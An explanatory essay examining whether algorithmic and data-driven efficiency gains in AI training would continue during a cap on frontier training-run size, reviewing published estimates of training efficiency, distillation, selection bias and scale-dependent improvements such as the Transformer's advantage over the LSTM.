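# Whether algorithmic AI progress continues during a pause on frontier training

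## What a frontier training pause stops and what it leaves running

A frontier training pause is a halt, by law, treaty or company decision, to AI training runs above some size or capability. Most proposals would stop only the largest runs and let smaller ones continue. Researchers use smaller runs to look for better training methods, and a better method produces a more capable model with the same amount of computing. A pause could therefore cap the size of training runs while the models trained at that size kept getting more capable.

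Suppose nobody may carry out a training run larger than the largest one to date for two years. When the two years end, a developer carries out a run of exactly that size. Is the resulting model better than one trained with the same amount of compute today, and if so, by how much?

Past cases suggest that algorithmic progress would continue during a pause on frontier training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than its GPT-3 from 2020 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although both took about the same amount of training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In August 2025 OpenAI also released GPT-5, then a new state of the art, which used less training computation than GPT-4.5 had a few months before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to a greater focus on the last stage of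 training. But these cases can't show what would have happened under a cap, because nobody was pausing in those years. Developers carried out many runs far larger than GPT-3 between 2020 and 2025, and could use what they learned from them in the later small ones.

### How developers make a large model

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers perform during it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the largest current runs at around 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP. "Compute" can refer either to total operations or to hardware capacity, measured in operations per second.

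Work on a new model starts with small experiments. Researchers train one small model with a change to the method and another without it, then compare the two. Ideas for changes are plentiful. In an interview quoted in the comments on the LessWrong post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, AI researcher Sholto Douglas says that researchers have long lists of ideas and that it is hard to choose which to pursue with poor information.

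Researchers test the ideas that survive in a series of larger runs. They then fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute, and use it to forecast the final model's error before they pay to train it. OpenAI published such a curve for GPT-4. Douglas warns that the trend doesn't always hold, and that some changes that help small models hurt large ones.

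Main training, or pre-training, comes next. The full-size model learns from a massive amount of text, and this has traditionally been the expensive step. Post-training follows, and includes further training on selected examples, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and practice with tools such as a web browser. It used to be very cheap by comparison. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving a finished model and found that the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Those figures predate reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before they answer. GPT-5 shows that a developer can now choose to spend a good deal more on post-training.

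A cap at the size of today's largest run still allows small experiments. It also allows most of the work of scaling them up, since a developer planning a run of today's size can still test at 1%, 10%, or 100% of that size. The cap stops main training runs above that size and any test runs above it for a bigger successor. Post-training of existing models continues unless the rule counts its FLOP towards the total.

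The cap limits the operations in any one run, but a laboratory that may not start its next big run still owns the hardware for it. Douglas says every pre-training team has to decide how to divide compute between research and scaling up the last thing that worked. If the big run isn't allowed, some of the spare capacity would presumably go to experiments, so a pause on large runs might even increase the compute used for small ones.

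### Measuring a better method

Algorithmic progress means changes in methods or data that cut the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better data, but the older term remains common.

If a developer needs 3 units of compute to reach some level of performance with method A but only 1 unit with method B, then method B has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 over method A. In the procedure that Davidson and colleagues describe, a developer trains one model with the old method and another with the new method, using the same compute C for each. The developer then estimates C′, the compute that the old method would need to match the new method's higher score. The gain is C′/C. The developer has to use the compute in the best way each method allows, because a badly planned run with the old method would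 inflate the gain.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. If method B has a gain of 3 over reference method A, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with B has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If developers would have made their runs ten times larger and switched from A to B over some period without a pause, effective compute would have grown thirtyfold. A cap prevents the tenfold increase in run size, and the dispute is about what happens to the threefold gain from better methods.

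That single number depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from the training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human examples and ratings, at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many standard language tests. The number can also be misleading when a small model learns from the output of a larger one, because the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Epoch AI adds that this technique, distillation, lets developers reach an existing level of capability with fewer resources but doesn't help them reach a higher one.

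The gain can also vary with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the number with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. An improvement is scale-independent if f(C) is about the same for every C, in which case a test at one size is enough to measure it, and scale-dependent if f(C) varies. Forethought illustrates a scale-dependent improvement with an imaginary method that is worth a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵.

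### Two views of what a pause would do

A commenter on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a LessWrong post about how fast image-recognition methods had improved, argues that a pause on large runs would barely affect algorithmic progress. Pause proposals almost always cover only very large runs, the commenter observes, while research on methods uses a lot of compute but spreads it over many small runs. The commenter concludes that even an indefinite stop to every run above the current size would at most roughly double the time to advanced AI, a delay of years rather than decades. This estimate assumes that methods have contributed about as much to progress as compute and data combined, so that losing either contribution would halve the rate of progress. The commenter expects less than a doubling, reasoning that methods contribute more on harder tasks.

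The evidence offered is how researchers have worked. Those looking for more efficient versions of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, mostly ran small experiments and extrapolated from the results. By the time they did a large training run, they generally knew how it would turn out.

Another commenter objected that compute causes algorithmic progress, so methods will stagnate when compute does. The premise seems right. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), researchers must run experiments to develop and validate new methods, so restricting compute may slow them down. The first commenter answered that a cap on large runs isn't a general stagnation of compute. Chips keep getting cheaper, and small experiments continue.

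A more serious objection is that individual experiments may need to be large. A participant in the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* argues that many ideas that looked promising at small scale gave no benefit, or did harm, at larger scale and in combination with everything else the developer was using. Frontier developers therefore test new methods in settings close to the one they care about. The participant guesses that this means within a factor of 100 of the final run's compute, but admits to having no first-hand evidence from inside a frontier company. Epoch AI cites a similar remark from Alex Paino, who has first-hand experience from helping to pre-train GPT-4.5, that lots of innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

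Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute both to develop and to validate. His team's own experiments used a tiny model with about 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the claim about large scale rests mainly on a reading of the literature. He also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though there are fewer truly frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed, and that a leading laboratory's small experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are powerful AI chips.

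This answer still leaves room for much algorithmic research during a pause. An experiment on a few hundred chips is far below today's largest run, so the cap would allow it. Taken literally, the guess that tests must be within a factor of 100 of the final run means that developers capped at 10²⁶ FLOP could still prove methods for final runs of up to 10²⁸ FLOP. The need for near-frontier tests would hold developers back if the cap were much lower than today's largest run, or if the real requirement is much stricter than a factor of 100. Developers kept using the transformer as their runs grew, which is a reason to doubt the strictest versions of the requirement, since those imply that nearly everything learned so far would be irrelevant to models ten or a hundred times larger.

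### Why the answer matters

The usual objection to a pause is that it creates an overhang, meaning capability that developers could gain quickly once the restriction ends because its ingredients accumulated in the meantime. The familiar ingredient is hardware. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose compute keeps growing while it waits, so it can catch up afterwards. An early pause still lowers total risk in this model, since a twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 to the accumulated risk during the wait and avoids 0.201 later. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the total. These results assume that the risk of each step forward grows only in proportion to speed. If it grows faster than that, a quick catch-up could add risk, and the paper mentions versions of this worry from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the philosopher Nick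 Bostrom. Better methods would add to the overhang from hardware. If they accumulate at close to the normal pace during a pause, the first large run afterwards benefits from both more chips and better methods. The jump is smaller, and the pause gains more time, if developing those methods requires large runs.

Progress under the cap also matters during the pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. According to the paper, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch the same dangerous model, and eventually someone could train that model on a small, unmonitored cluster of chips.

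### Discovering, validating and realising a gain

People who argue about whether progress "needs" large runs often have different needs in mind, and it helps to take them separately.

Some algorithmic improvements may be impossible to discover in small training runs. A participant in the *Slow corporations* discussion doubts that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could have produced reasoning models or training on human feedback, because models that weak can't learn the behaviour. Epoch AI argues that these ideas could have come up at small scale, or did, but that only larger models could show that they worked. Under a cap at today's size, researchers could still experiment on models far stronger than GPT-2, but it is unclear whether the next idea of this kind will need a model stronger than any that exists.

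Validation at scale concerns whether developers can trust an improvement without a large run. The failures that Douglas and Paino describe fall into this category. An idea can be public for years while nobody is willing to risk building an expensive model on it.

If a method has a small gain at the permitted run size and a huge one far above it, a cap prevents developers from getting most of the gain, even if everyone is certain it exists. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of past progress was like this and needed ever-growing compute to produce its benefits. Forethought concludes that, if future progress is similar, a hard cap on run size would be more effective than earlier estimates implied. It concedes that the evidence is mostly about pre-training and that nobody has comparable measurements for reinforcement learning.

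Because of this, the two-year question and the overhang question can have different answers. Suppose that in the first year of a pause, researchers find a method with a gain of 1.2 at the permitted size and 5 at a hundred times that size. A developer who does a run of today's size at the end of the pause gets a slightly better model. A developer who later does a run a hundred times larger gets the full factor of 5, if it trusts the method enough to use it. If the method could not be found below the cap, neither developer would have it, and the search would begin only when large runs resumed.

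## How fast training efficiency has improved, and how well that is known

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability has been falling severalfold each year. Epoch AI's essay on the subject gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and says that the number might change from one day to the next. Over two years, that interval compounds to an efficiency gain of anywhere from 4 to 2,500 times.

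To get these figures, researchers collect data on existing models' training compute, release dates and some measure of capability. They then calculate the yearly rate in one of two ways.

### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed capability

The simpler way to measure training efficiency is to pick a level of capability and compare the first model known to have reached it with later models that did so using less compute. Plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, the compute falls along a rough line whose slope gives the yearly rate of improvement. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, halved about every 16 months.

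The measured rate of improvement depends on the performance level chosen. Early models could reach an easy level just by using more compute, so better methods seem to matter little there, while at a hard level they seem to explain nearly everything. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), this choice could change the rate that Hernandez and Brown found by about a factor of ten. Language models show the same problem on a smaller scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved about every 6 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another model from 2019, halved every 15 months.

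The highest recent estimates come from measuring how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score falls. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. For each score level, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year. The 60 in the title is an average that gives more weight to the levels Scher judged more informative.

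Another way to measure efficiency gains is to hold compute fixed and see how much capability rises, which is closer to what a cap on run size would do. Epoch AI compared the MMLU scores of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. It then used the relation between compute and MMLU score among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute the older approach would have needed to match the newer score. This gives an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year, though from a single pair of models and a single test.

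### Fitting capability to compute and time

The alternative is to fit one formula to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from a standard scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no model could remove. The other letters are constants to be fitted. (In practice they mostly left E out, because their data couldn't pin it down.)

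"Algorithmic progress in language models" assumes that better methods make each parameter and each token of training data more effective, at steady exponential rates. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The paper's central values imply rates of about 0.06 a year for parameters and 0.90 for data, which sum to 0.96. Since e^0.96 is about 2.6, the compute needed to reach the same error would fall by a factor of about 2.6 each year. The median of the paper's full analysis is close to this, with the compute requirement halving every 8.4 months, or falling by a factor of about 2.7 a year. People usually round this to 3.

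This estimate is based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The estimated rate implies that better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so larger runs still contributed more. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues are wary of the 22,000 figure because they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain. They also expect that some improvements stop helping as models grow, in which case multiplying the yearly gains together overstates the total. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, at least 10,000 times less than today's largest runs.

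Prediction error on Wikipedia is also a narrow measure of what a recent model can do, and most other tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, so that a model's expected score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 gets 2.09 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed a simple relation between a model's capability C and its training compute F:

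C = k log F + b

The constant k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Its average across the families was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

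This also gives a direct estimate of the gain from better methods alone. At a fixed run size, capability rose by about 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so on these numbers better methods supplied a bit more than half of recent progress and larger runs the rest.

The estimated rate of improvement depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. When k is lower, better methods must explain more of the observed progress. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies that training efficiency improves by a factor of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 family's k of 0.12 implies a factor of 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues had only four models in each family and don't know why Llama 3.1 is different.

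Epoch AI also lists an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They fitted a statistical model too, and estimated that training efficiency tripled each year.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical model, pre-training only | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
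| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Statistical model, with k from Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Simple regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across capability levels |
| MIRI (Scher) | Fixed capability | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× (80%), around an overall guess of 20× |
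| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The interval in the top row comes from the NeurIPS conference version of the 2024 paper, which puts the halving time at 2 to 22 months. The original version gave a narrower 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year.

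The older and newer figures differ partly because the 2024 paper leaves out post-training, while the later estimates include some of it. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, criticised Scher's method but agreed that 3 times a year is too low an estimate of how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The estimates are also less independent than they look in a table, because several draw on Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI's essay reviews some studies that its own author worked on.

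### What could make these figures wrong

The estimates rest on very few data points. Ho, Denain and colleagues tracked fixed capability levels with between 6 and 12 models at each level, and the resulting rates of improvement ranged from 2× to 400×. With so few models, a single unusual pair can badly distort an estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in one month, or 5¹² (about 244 million) times in a year. More likely, Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its level of capability.

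Developers often don't publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it or leave the model out. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one participant expects that leaving out proprietary models lowers the estimates of progress, presumably because they include some of the most efficient models. The exception is when the data start with an inefficient model such as Grok, which makes later progress look faster than it was. That doesn't seem to explain Scher's result, because several capability levels without such models still give estimates of 16 to 26 times a year. Even less information is available about post-training compute, and none of the estimates captures that stage properly.

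The effect of better methods is also hard to separate from the effect of more compute, because developers adopted both together. Models trained with unusually little compute for their year would help, but there are few of them. Researchers can't easily fill this gap by training more, because techniques for large models often do worse than older ones at small sizes, according to a comment on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*.

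Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raises what may be the most damaging objection. The formula in the 2024 paper includes a model's size, data and date, but not who trained it, so it treats all laboratories in the same year as having equally good methods, although they obviously don't. Whitfill shows that this biases the result if the quality of a laboratory's methods is related to how much compute it chooses to use.

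Suppose one laboratory uses ten times as much compute as another in the same year and also has methods that are twice as good. Its total advantage is equivalent to a factor of 20 in compute, but the formula includes only the factor of 10, so it overestimates how much compute improves a model. It then converts later improvements in methods into too little compute, which makes the estimated rate of improvement too low. If the laboratory with more compute has worse methods, the estimated rate is too high.

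The bias could be large enough that true growth is as much as nine times slower than the 2024 paper estimated, according to Epoch AI. If this applies to the exponential growth rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.13 a year instead of 3. That is an extreme case, and the estimate could equally be too low. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how good each laboratory's methods are, so nobody can correct for the bias.

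*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids the problem by measuring the effect of compute within a single family of models, but its estimate of 6 times a year depends on twelve Llama models. When Ho, Denain and colleagues used every model with known compute, the estimate fell to 2.7 times a year. They expect this figure to be too low, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

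Both kinds of statistical model also assume a particular mathematical form. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that fitting a scaling law in effect averages over all capability levels, so researchers don't have to choose one, but that the assumed law is unlikely to be exactly true.

Finally, developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published ones, equal to about a fifth of a year of frontier progress, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that tuning explains only a small part of the measured gains. But the test is fairly weak, because they counted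 a benchmark as tuned if any of eight developers had ever reported a score on it.

### Better data or better algorithms

If training efficiency improves tenfold each year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI notes that the two networks don't look nearly different enough for that. Part of the explanation may be that some changes help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute close to 90% of the gain they could account for, measured on a log scale, to such changes. Differences in training data are the other likely explanation.

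Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most algorithmic progress has come from better training data. Developers used to train on more or less raw web pages. They now filter the text heavily, choose the mixture with care, and add synthetic data (text written by other models), much of it aimed at tasks they want the new model to do well. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Spending on this scale suggests that data makes a significant difference.

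*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by combining the gains from individual algorithms. It puts all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at less than a factor of 10, excluding the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, contribute a factor of 2 or 3. Five smaller changes together contribute less than a factor of 1.5, and the post allows another factor of 2 for everything else.

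As a check, the post looks at nanochat, a small open training project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. The post's suggested breakdown is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fuller use of the chips and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40 over seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year, and data accounts for a little more than half of that reduction on a log scale.

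The breakdown is a guess chosen to fit the total, by an author who has never trained a language model. It also concerns a very small model, which would miss much of the benefit of some methods if they help more in large runs. Still, it shows that costs can fall dramatically without a dramatic improvement in algorithms.

The measured rates don't settle how much of the progress comes from better data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. In their central estimates, nearly all progress comes from data (0.90 a year against 0.06 for parameters). This seems to support Millidge, but Epoch AI says small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse the split. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, so data may not fully explain the measured rates.

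During a pause, a developer could still improve its data by filtering text, hiring experts or writing new practice tasks, since none of these requires a large training run. If much of the gain in training efficiency comes from such work, much of it would still be available under a cap on run size. But better data might help more in larger runs, and nobody has measured whether it does.

### Distillation and catching up

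Distillation is the clearest case of data making training cheaper. A developer starts with a capable finished model, called the teacher, and gives it a large number of questions or tasks. The developer stores the teacher's answers, often with the reasoning written out, and can throw away the bad ones. A smaller model, the student, then trains on what is left. It sees page after page of worked solutions, which are rare in ordinary web text, and so it reaches similar scores with much less training. (Strictly speaking, distillation means training the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, but people now use the term for both.)

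Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives more recent figures for students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. On MATH, an easier test, the smaller student scored 83.9% and R1 scored 97.3%. The saving therefore depends heavily on the test. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI thinks distillation probably cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep all of the teacher's skills.

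DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT, but the usual count of its training compute leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Counted this way, the compute needed for BERT-level performance would appear to fall more than thirtyfold when DistilBERT appeared, although nobody had found a way to train BERT itself with less compute.

Distillation is also limited by the teacher model. The student learns to reproduce answers the teacher can already give, so its gains stop near the teacher's level. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can produce a model almost as good with much less compute, but using another 10²⁵ FLOP for distillation can't produce a better one. That would take a stronger teacher or another kind of training. This limit isn't strict, since a developer can combine distillation with reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled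 o3, a leading reasoning model when it came out, from the larger GPT-4.5.

This is why Scher's title includes the term "catch-up". Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the best developers can get from their largest runs. Distillation speeds up catch-up progress a great deal and frontier progress much less, so a catch-up rate of 16 times a year is little evidence of how fast frontier progress is.

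During a pause, small developers could keep distilling the best existing models, so capabilities that now require a huge training run would take much less compute. But if the cap on training also held back stronger teacher models, distillation would eventually stop producing gains, and the best model trainable under the cap would have to improve in other ways.

### No estimate comes from a pause

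Developers made their training runs larger throughout the years these studies cover, with training compute doubling roughly every six months from 2014 to 2023. A statistical model can control for compute, but the methods in its data still came from people who could test them in larger and larger runs and had good reason to look for methods that work well in such runs.

Some of the measured progress may have come from growth in training compute rather than new inventions, because a scale-dependent improvement gains a bigger advantage over the old method as runs get larger. Forethought summarises Gundlach and colleagues as arguing that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without growth in compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of progress could depend on run size, but they had too few frontier models of different sizes to test this and assumed that it doesn't.

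The closest thing to a natural experiment is the year before Epoch AI's essay, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI considers better data the more likely explanation. This mildly supports the view that progress would continue under a cap. But developers could still start a larger run whenever they thought it worthwhile, and nobody has measured the yearly rate of improvement after a long period in which larger runs were ruled out.

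## Improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run

The Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced is greater in large training runs than in small ones. A cap on run size would stop an advantage like this from growing, but developers would still benefit from it at the permitted size.

### How a gain comes to depend on compute

Whether the gain f(C) changes with the size of the run depends on the scaling laws of the old and new methods. Suppose that the part of the prediction error that training can remove falls as a power of compute:

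old method: error = P × C^(−p)

new method: error = Q × C^(−q)

A larger exponent means that the error falls faster as runs grow. By definition, the new method's error at C/f(C) equals the old method's error at C. Solving for f gives

f(C) = (P/Q)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same in every run. For example, if both exponents are 0.1 and the old method's removable error is always 10% higher than the new method's, then f is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, at any size. The factor is this large because, with such small exponents, the old method needs much more compute to reach a slightly lower error. If q is larger than p, the power of C is positive and the gain keeps growing as C increases.

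Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, the leading design for language before the Transformer, and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. With these exponents, f(C) grows as C^0.28, so a tenfold larger run multiplies the gain by about 1.9. Here C is the compute used by the old method's run, but a cap would limit the new method's run. If C is instead the compute used by the new method's run, the gain grows as C^(q/p − 1), or about C^0.39, which is a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase.

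The two fitted lines also cross at around 10¹³ FLOP. If they held at such small amounts of compute, the LSTM would be the better choice for any run below that point.

### Changes within the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study of language models had estimated for roughly the decade to 2023. They started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

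The largest gain from any single change was a factor of 1.87, which came from moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer. This step keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. Replacing the older SGD with AdamW, a modern rule for adjusting parameters, gave a factor of 1.67. Rotary encoding, which represents each word's position, gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

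The combined gain from several changes was also smaller than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes made since 2017 all at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 they would expect from multiplying the separate results. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, they measured a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 from multiplication. Their explanation is that an older component does worse in a system built around its replacement, as a Model T engine would in a modern car, so reversing one change alone makes that change look more important than it was.

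The size of this shortfall depends on how one measures it. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted curves, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 isn't that far below 3.55. Multiplying overstates the total either way, which matters when estimating what small experiments could achieve during a pause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Josephson quotes, has said that frontier companies regularly find small gains of around 1.2, sometimes find ones of around 2, and very occasionally find ones of around 10. Ten separate gains of 1.2 would multiply to about 6, but a developer who combined them could well get less.

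These changes seem to help about equally in runs of different sizes. Gundlach and colleagues trained the modern Transformer and the "retro" version, with the four changes reversed, at a range of sizes. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern version and 0.089 for the retro one. Taken literally, that difference would raise the gain by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, but they treat the gain as constant. Training with SGD and with AdamW also gave nearly the same exponent.

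### The Transformer against the LSTM

An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a Transformer looks at all the earlier words at once. To compare them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, which are fairly old AI chips.

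On the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as the target error falls. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the lowest possible error, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

At the typical run sizes of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the curves imply a roughly 77-fold gain. Other estimates for that period are similar. The 2024 study estimated a factor of 60, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated 20 to 50 by comparing published translation systems. The original Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match a system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of 23. A larger version used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match one that used 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 52.

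Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolate the curves a long way, to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, and estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer.

A further factor of 3.7 comes from a better balance between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, based on small experiments that turned out to be misleading. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and data should instead grow together. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain by assuming the Chinchilla scaling law is true and calculating how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule. The waste is close to zero at around 10²⁰ FLOP and grows steadily above that. They didn't train any models to measure the gain, and they don't know how many developers followed the older rule.

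Smaller changes contribute a further factor of 2.6, which includes an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 is a factor of about 3,360. On a log scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of that gain, or 88% when combined with the rebalancing.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic efficiency improved only about 20-fold over the same eleven years. That is a factor of 1.3 a year, compared with 2.1 a year for a developer whose runs grew with the trend. Hardware improved by more than 20-fold over a decade, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so someone who trained tiny models throughout those years would have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

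### Fast progress against an old method, none against a recent one

A yearly rate of progress is always measured against an older method. When improvements help more in larger training runs, the measured rate can depend mostly on which older method is chosen.

Gundlach and colleagues consider a hypothetical developer who trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer each year, using the same recipe but more compute. They calculate that each model's gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even though the developer has made no algorithmic advance, because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs grow. The gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2.

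Developers dropped the 2020 rule for balancing model size and data years ago, so avoiding it no longer makes each new model better than the last. The calculated benefit of avoiding it still grows with the size of the training run. By the paper's formula, following the rule would reduce compute efficiency by a factor of roughly 100 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The yearly rates estimated from past models therefore don't carry over directly to a pause. The relevant measure under a cap is how much compute today's best method would need to match what next year's best method achieves within the cap.

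The developer in the example still gets a better model every year, because Transformers improve with more compute. Reference dependence affects how much of that improvement people credit to algorithms and how much to compute.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest runs in these experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by their size and data. The headline figures are for runs about 100,000 times larger, so a small inaccuracy in the exponents changes them greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860.

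Gundlach and colleagues' own total has also changed a lot. Forethought quotes 21,400 from the first version of their paper, for a slightly different period. A conference abstract gives 6,930, and the revised paper gives 3,360. The share from scale-dependent changes has stayed near 90%, and those changes accounted for most of the gain in every sensitivity test. The claim that most of the gain grew with scale is therefore much more robust than any particular total.

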